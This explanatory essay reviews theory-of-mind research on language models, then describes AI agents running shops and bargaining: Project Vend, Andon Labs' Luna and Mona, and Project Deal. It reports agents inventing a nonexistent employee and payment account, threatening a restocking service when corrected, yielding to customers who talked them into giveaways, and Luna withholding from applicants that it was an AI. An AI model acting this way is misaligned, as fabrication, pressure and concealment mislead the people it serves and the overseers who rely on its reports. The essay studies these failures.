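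### Popcorn and chocolate

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave 40 new tasks of these two kinds to 11 language models. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about the same share as six-year-olds in earlier studies. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and the smaller and older models solved none. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language, since human writing often describes people with different beliefs.

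Each task had eight scenarios. In the popcorn task, Sam is wrong about the bag's contents in the original story but should be right in three others, where she looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in it. The other four scenarios repeat these with popcorn and chocolate swapped. For each scenario, the model had to identify both the real contents and Sam's belief. He counted the task as solved only if the model got all 16 answers right.

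This rules out some shortcuts. A model that always took Sam's belief from the label would get 12 of the 16 answers right but fail the task, because it would be wrong whenever Sam had looked or been told. The strict scoring can also hide fairly good performance. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each answer right would solve only about 19% of the tasks, close to GPT-3.5's score.

Kosinski added the true-belief scenarios after criticism of an earlier version of the study. The best-known critic was the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he changed details of the popcorn story and measured how likely GPT-3.5 was to complete a sentence about Sam's belief with "chocolate".

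| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Only the first answer is right. If Sam can't read or see inside, she has no reason to believe "popcorn" either, so that version has no correct completion. GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details unrelated to Sam. With the transparent bag, a different prompt about what Sam loves eating made "popcorn" the likelier word, but an extra space in the story switched it back to "chocolate".

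Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 100 questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized a table instead of learning to multiply. That is a good argument against GPT-3.5 having a general grasp of belief, but a failure can also have a narrower cause. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often miss the commonsense point that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it.

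GPT-4's results fit this explanation. In Kosinski's version of the popcorn story where Sam opens the bag and looks inside, GPT-4 said "popcorn" 88.5% of the time, and when a cousin had told her the contents, 99.6% of the time. But *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 still did badly later that year on a set of altered stories, some with transparent containers.

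Strachan and colleagues also gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations, perhaps because they recognized a familiar kind of story and missed the change. This weakens Ullman's case considerably, because he assumed that the alterations wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. A model's failure on an altered story is strong evidence that it lacks a theory of mind only if people pass the same story.

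### Did Lisa know the curtains were new?

The altered stories were a side experiment in a larger comparison of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people. All three models did about as well as people on standard false-belief stories, where nearly every answer was correct. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony, understanding hints, and explaining stories about things like misdirection. Keller and Eisenmann point out that GPT-4 had probably seen the published tests in training, but Strachan and colleagues had also written new items for each published test, and GPT-4 did about equally well on those.

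GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test, which uses stories where someone says something hurtful without realizing it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but it usually answered that it couldn't tell from the story what Lisa knew.

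This is literally true, so the error might have been caution rather than a failure to understand Lisa. Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. But a model that always assumed ignorance would also have got every item right. To check for this, the researchers wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that they did, or gave no hint either way.

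GPT-4's answers changed with the hints, as people's did. Without a hint, it gave unsure answers in 42 of 90 cases (47%), compared with 28 of 303 (9%) for people. Strachan and colleagues think training against hallucination may have made it less likely to guess.

LLaMA2, by contrast, had scored higher than people on the original faux pas test. In the new stories, it answered much the same way whether the speaker seemed to know or the story gave no hint, and it always said that somebody had made an offensive remark. Its high score on the original test probably came from a tendency to assume the speaker didn't know, since the correct answer there was always "no". In this case, GPT-4's score was better evidence of understanding than LLaMA2's, even though it was below the human score.

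### Moldy chips

Most of these tests consist of direct questions about somebody's beliefs. In ordinary life, people usually have to work out what others believe without being asked. For example, if you see a colleague heading for a meeting that has moved, you realize that she hasn't heard and tell her. A system can be good at answering questions about beliefs and still fail to use the answers when deciding what to do.

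Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested for this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (Pay.)
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

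The story doesn't mention that Mary can't see into the can, so the reader has to infer it. LLMs wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human checkers approved. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
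|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The first column shows that every model here except GPT-3.5 could say what the person knew, so that failure has largely disappeared. The models did much worse in the other two columns. GPT-5 almost always recognized that people like Mary were unaware of the problem, but it predicted the wrong behavior in more than a third of the stories and misjudged the behavior in 60%.

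Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. The models answered as if Mary knew about the mold, a mistake very similar to the three-year-olds'. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it reasoned about the danger to the neighbor without first considering whether the neighbor knew about the snake.

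This also counts against Strachan and colleagues' suggestion that false-belief tests may be easier for a model than for a person because a model has no perspective of its own to suppress. What a model reads in the first sentence of the story seems to affect its predictions about people who haven't read that sentence.

The third question is a less convincing test than the second because "reasonable" is ambiguous. Buying moldy chips is a bad choice given the facts but a sensible one given what Mary knows. In one answer, Claude called such an action unreasonable whether or not the person knew about the problem, so it may have been judging the outcome rather than the person. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings with three of the models, and none of these models ever scored above 30%, but a reworded question could still have the same ambiguity.

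A prediction about what Mary will do next doesn't have this problem. A model might still expect the mold to matter because storytellers don't usually mention such things for no reason, but people read a sample of 50 of the same stories, and their accuracy fell much less than the models' between the first question and the other two. This baseline is small, and only one person answered each question. Adults aren't perfect at using what they know about others either. Gu and colleagues cite a laboratory task in which people often reach for an object that the person giving the instructions can't see.

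Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for theory of mind in their definition of AGI. The *SimpleToM* scores suggest that this mark was too generous, at least if theory of mind includes predicting what people will do, as it usually does.

### What a hint can do

Gu and colleagues then tried to help three of the models. For GPT-4o, the results were as follows.

| Help in the prompt | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
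|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| A reminder of GPT-4o's own answer about what the person knows | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Advice to think carefully about what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| Both the reminder and the advice | 93.5% | 94.7% |

The advice in the fourth row doesn't reveal what anyone in the story knows, so GPT-4o still had to work that out. The advice removed most of the errors, so GPT-4o's main weakness here seems to be not noticing when somebody's knowledge matters. Zouhar and colleagues didn't try this kind of vague hint with their mistranslated sentences.

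This is still a serious weakness, because users won't normally supply the hint. Gu and colleagues imagine an assistant that has read about a banned growth hormone in a restaurant's burgers. If the assistant assumes that Matt, an athlete who eats there regularly, also knows about the hormone, it will expect him to refuse the burger and won't warn him.

More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. Setting o1 to think harder raised its score for predicting behavior only from 58.8% to 60.2%. Newer models don't always score higher, either. The early o1-preview did much better at predicting behavior than the finished o1 or GPT-5, although GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on the question about reasonableness. The newest model Gu and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so these scores don't show how Astra or the other leading models of late 2026 would do.

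### Harder stories and live interaction

Some newer tests use more complicated stories. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories in which it is hard to track who believes what. On these stories, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance. Like the Last Translation Benchmark, ExploreToM doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

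The survey also describes a role-playing test in which the model writes down a character's thoughts before each line of dialogue. The test covers first-order beliefs (what a character believes) and second-order beliefs (what a character thinks another believes). Even strong models did worse than people, especially at understanding false beliefs. This is more worrying than the ExploreToM result, because keeping a character's knowledge separate from your own is a basic part of playing any role.

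*CogToM* (2026) tests a much wider range of abilities, with 46 types of task and more than 8,000 items. It compares models' results with how far people agree on the answers and with the ages at which children reach each stage. The comparison suggests models may show a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy can be hard for machines. If so, giving a model a mental age is risky, because a model that matches six-year-olds on false-belief stories may be far ahead of them at one social skill and behind them at another.

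Other researchers test whether a model can act on its understanding of someone. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses a multi-step persuasion task, and *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan and act to bring about beliefs in others. Such tasks are closer to ordinary social life because the model has to work out whose beliefs matter. A good test would make success depend on something only the other person knows, such as what they want, rather than on how many facts the model produces.

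### Tracking beliefs or matching stories?

These results have two main interpretations. Models may represent what other people believe and use this to answer questions, or they may have learned patterns common in stories, such as a character leaving the room and later looking in the wrong place.

The best evidence for the second reading comes from one of Ullman's changes to the object-moving test. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves too, and both later return. GPT-3.5 had correctly predicted that John would expect the cat in the basket. When Ullman asked about Mark, it also gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had put the cat in the box himself. The wording is slightly confusing, because the story adds that neither knows what happened while they were away. Still, a model that was keeping track of Mark's knowledge probably would not be so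 confident of the wrong answer.

GPT-4's results are harder to explain in this way. In stories written for the experiment, it distinguished remarks that showed ignorance from remarks that showed knowledge, whereas a fixed pattern like "the speaker didn't know" would have given the same answer to both. GPT-4o improved when told to consider what each person was aware of, which also suggests an ability it wasn't using. I think the most likely explanation is that these models can often work out what others believe, but don't do so consistently unless the prompt draws attention to it.

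In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend testing language models as psychologists test animals and young children. Researchers would rule out simpler explanations one at a time, including learned associations, and build a case from several kinds of evidence. This seems better than expecting any single test to settle the question.

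Ullman is more skeptical. He thinks someone could reasonably trust theory-of-mind tests for children but deny that a model has a theory of mind even if it passed all of them. Children learn from far less language than models do, and we have reason to think their minds work differently. He also warns that once researchers publish a list of a model's failures, developers can train the next model on it. These are good reasons not to rely on public tests, but if no behavior could ever be enough, the evidence has to come from how the model produces its answers.

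Some researchers have looked inside the networks. Kosinski cites work showing that other people's beliefs can be accurately decoded from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes related work on true and false beliefs that used materials designed for studies recording single neurons in people.

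To decode a belief, researchers can give a model many stories, some in which a character's belief is true and some in which it is false, and record the numbers inside the network. They then train a simple program to use those numbers to tell the two kinds of story apart, and test it on new stories. If it succeeds, the network contains information that distinguishes true beliefs from false ones. But the program might be detecting something that goes along with false beliefs, such as a character leaving the room. The model also might not use the information when it answers.

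Changing the numbers is a better test. In the story about the cat, researchers could alter only the numbers that seem to represent John's belief. If the model then said that John would look in the box, but still gave the cat's real location correctly, those numbers would be influencing its answers about John in the way a belief should.

A similar experiment could explain the results for Mary and her chips. Researchers could check whether the network represents her ignorance of the mold when it predicts what she will do, or only when someone asks what she knows. If it does in both cases, the model infers what Mary knows but fails to use this in its prediction. If it does only after the direct question, the model isn't tracking Mary's knowledge as it reads, and developers would have to train it to do so without being asked.

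## Dealing with people over weeks

The stories in theory-of-mind tests are only a few sentences long, and even the debaters' conversations lasted only 14 minutes. Most people socialize mainly with colleagues, relatives and neighbors they will meet again. To get on with these people, they have to keep agreements, remember who did what, and sometimes refuse a request from somebody they will see the next day.

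### Taking turns

The simplest model of a lasting relationship is a game that the same two players repeat. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models play ten-round games against each other, simple programs and people. One game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. In the table, GPT-4 is the player who prefers football, and its points come first.

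| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chooses football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4 chooses ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

The fair solution is to take turns, which gives each player 85 points over ten rounds. GPT-4 tended to stick to its own favorite, even against a program that alternated. If it always chooses football against such a program, they make the same choice in only five rounds, so GPT-4 gets 50 points and the program gets 35. Always choosing football would earn GPT-4 100 points against a partner who always gave in, but this program kept alternating.

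When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's moves, it soon did so correctly, but it didn't use these predictions when choosing its own moves. When they told it to predict the other player's move before choosing, it started taking turns and coordinated better with human players. Similarly, in Gu and colleagues' example of Mary and her moldy chips, GPT-4o correctly identified what she believed but used that information properly only after a hint.

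In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or cheat, GPT-4 cheated for the rest of the game after its partner cheated once. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Ten rounds of a game with fixed payoffs also leave out most of what makes relationships difficult, such as people who lie or change their minds.

### A shop in an office

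In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the company's messaging system. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

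The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances. But employees easily persuaded it to hand out discount codes, then used them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

One employee asked Claudius why it offered staff 25% off when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop giving out discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shop lost money, most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

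It also invented people and agreements. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On 31 March, it described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, though nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning, it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this episode or why it ended.

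### What the second phase fixed

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that the business largely stopped having weeks with a loss, even as it expanded to New York and London. The agent now had customer records, reminders, payment links that let it collect money before ordering, and a display of what each item had cost. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic lists among the most effective changes.

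Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash approved requests to treat a customer leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price instead of part of it. This is not surprising, because Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same tendency to please customers.

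Some of the remaining failures show how readily the agents believed people. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The suggestion then became "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had proposed the original name, and Claudius announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, but backed down as soon as someone else objected.

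It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and the employees were getting tired of asking for discounts. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal were new to the machine. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated the one in their office into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt. Claudius had become much better at serving honest customers, but people could still exploit it.

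### Luna hires staff

Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna the much bigger job of running a shop, Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 with a three-year lease. Luna had $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock and prices, hired a muralist and shop assistants, and ran the shop through email, a phone line, security cameras and a company card. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the staff with guaranteed pay, so nobody's livelihood depends only on Luna.

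Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them a job after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It sometimes didn't mention that it was an AI unless they asked. One employee says in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that her interview went smoothly, but that she found it jarring when Luna revealed only towards the end that it was an AI. Luna said that disclosing this in the job listing would confuse candidates and deter good ones. That shows some understanding of how applicants would react, but little concern for whether they would want to know.

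Luna was worse at keeping track of arrangements. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if anyone could come in. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that the shop closed for three days because Luna had forgotten to schedule anyone. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, and the shop assistant had no authority to take their money. They emailed back and forth with Luna for about two weeks, during which it sent faulty payment links and contradictory instructions and sometimes didn't reply, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

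The shop has not made a profit, and had lost $13,000 by NDTV's report in April. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) puts the loss at $62,000 over four months and reports that Luna paid rent late and approved leave requests without question. These details are less certain than the others because they come from an essay about AGI rather than Andon Labs' own account, but they fit the shop's early losses and Luna's treatment of its staff.

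The loss is weak evidence about Luna's social ability. A gift shop in an expensive neighborhood can fail even if its owner is charming and well organized, and Luna's stock included 999 surplus toilet seat covers. How Luna handled one employee's lateness is better evidence.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Before hiring this employee, Luna had written a handbook. According to TechFeed's summary of a report in The Decoder, the handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if more followed. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals. It gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but took no further action.

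Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this prompt, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had suggested that a human deliver the news in conversation, which was probably kinder than an email from an agent.

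The staff disagree about what it is like to work for Luna. One told Pirate Wires (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had because his boss was "a damn near non-entity". Others called the experience "nauseating and disgusting" (Ynetnews, *AI agent put in charge of human workers*). Both could be accurate, since some people would enjoy an absent boss and others would hate answering to a machine.

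Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages the baristas. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. The baristas eventually put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. A human manager would normally notice that the staff had stopped taking the orders seriously and try to win back their respect.

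### Agents that bargain for people

An agent can also act on someone's behalf. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then had an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents bargained with each other on Slack for a week without consulting the employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the actual goods and, on average, rated the deals as fair.

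The agents had to infer a lot from a short interview, and sometimes did so uncannily well. One guessed its owner's taste so accurately that it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The purchase was useless, and the agent could have avoided it by asking him one question.

Anthropic ran three more versions of the market, in which the deals didn't count. In two of them, it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect after controlling for the asking price.

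The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. If each person had chosen by tossing a coin, at least 17 would have preferred Opus about one time in six.

The studies of correlations between benchmarks didn't test whether social skill improves along with other abilities. The stronger model also bargained better, which is a little evidence that it does, but the comparison covers only two models from the same company. The agents also dealt with other agents, not people, and most of their deals were one-off sales, so a seller had little to lose by driving a hard bargain.

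### Bad memory or bad judgment?

An agent that runs a shop for months can't keep the whole history in its context window, so it works from notes. It has to decide what to write down and later recognize when a note is relevant. Human managers have the same problem, but they usually remember having written the rules for their staff. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories, and an agent with that weakness will break promises even if it understands people well.

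Some of the failures above look like failures of memory, and others don't.

| Failure | Could poor memory explain it? |
|---|---|
| Claudius brought back discounts it had promised to end | Partly; it may have lost track of the promise, but it also liked to say yes |
| Claudius gave a tungsten cube away | No; it only had to refuse |
| Claudius accepted Mihir as chief executive | No; the claim and the lack of evidence were both in front of it |
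| Luna lost the rota | Yes |
| Luna tolerated 17 late arrivals | Partly; it forgot the handbook, but it had recorded six of them |

Luna's handbook was still in storage, but nothing had prompted Luna to search for it. Once somebody told it to look for the rules, it applied them. A larger memory wouldn't solve this problem by itself, but a reminder to check the handbook after every late arrival might. The procedures that helped Claudius worked in a similar way, by making it look things up before it answered.

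Handling many tasks at once makes this worse. Puresource News describes an agent that, while preparing for an event, lost track of several orders and marked items as bought when they weren't. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. A manager's job consists largely of parallel tasks, many of them promises to different people.

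Claudius also tended to give in to whoever had spoken last. It dropped its discounts when one employee criticized them and offered them again when others asked. It withdrew its offer to the security officer when someone objected. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them run a business like a friend who wants to be nice. That seems plausible, and it would also explain why the manager, Seymour Cash, was so generous. If so, developers could probably train a firmer shopkeeper, but they would have to avoid making one that distrusts every customer. GPT-4 erred in that direction when it refused to forgive a single betrayal.

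To separate the two causes, researchers could run two copies of the same shop, with actors making the same requests in both. Before each reply, the AI in the first shop would automatically see every relevant promise and rule, while the AI in the second would have only its own notes. Mistakes that only the second AI made would be due to memory. If the first AI still gave away tungsten cubes, better memory wouldn't be enough to prevent that.

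### How would a person have done?

None of these business experiments gave a person the same job under the same conditions. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the late employee much sooner, and he told a Fortune conference in June 2026 that people couldn't do much better than the latest vending machine agent. Both are opinions from someone whose company builds and tests these agents. Project Deal had no comparison market where the employees bargained for themselves, so it doesn't show whether the agents got better or worse deals than the employees would have.

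The amount of human help also makes comparisons difficult. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the aim as letting an agent run a business with no human input. In practice, the agents made all the business decisions but could get help with ordering and physical tasks from Andon Labs staff for a fee, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Anthropic employees also helped Claudius out of trouble with its customers, and Andon Labs prompted Luna to deal with an employee's lateness. New human managers get help from colleagues too, but they usually know when to ask for it.

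A fair comparison wouldn't be too expensive. A person could run an identical fridge for two months, using only Slack, the same tools and the same budget, with customers who didn't know which shopkeeper was human. Some people would give away too many discounts, especially to colleagues who kept asking. But most would probably learn within a week which colleagues were joking, and would remember this when the same colleagues came back with a new trick.
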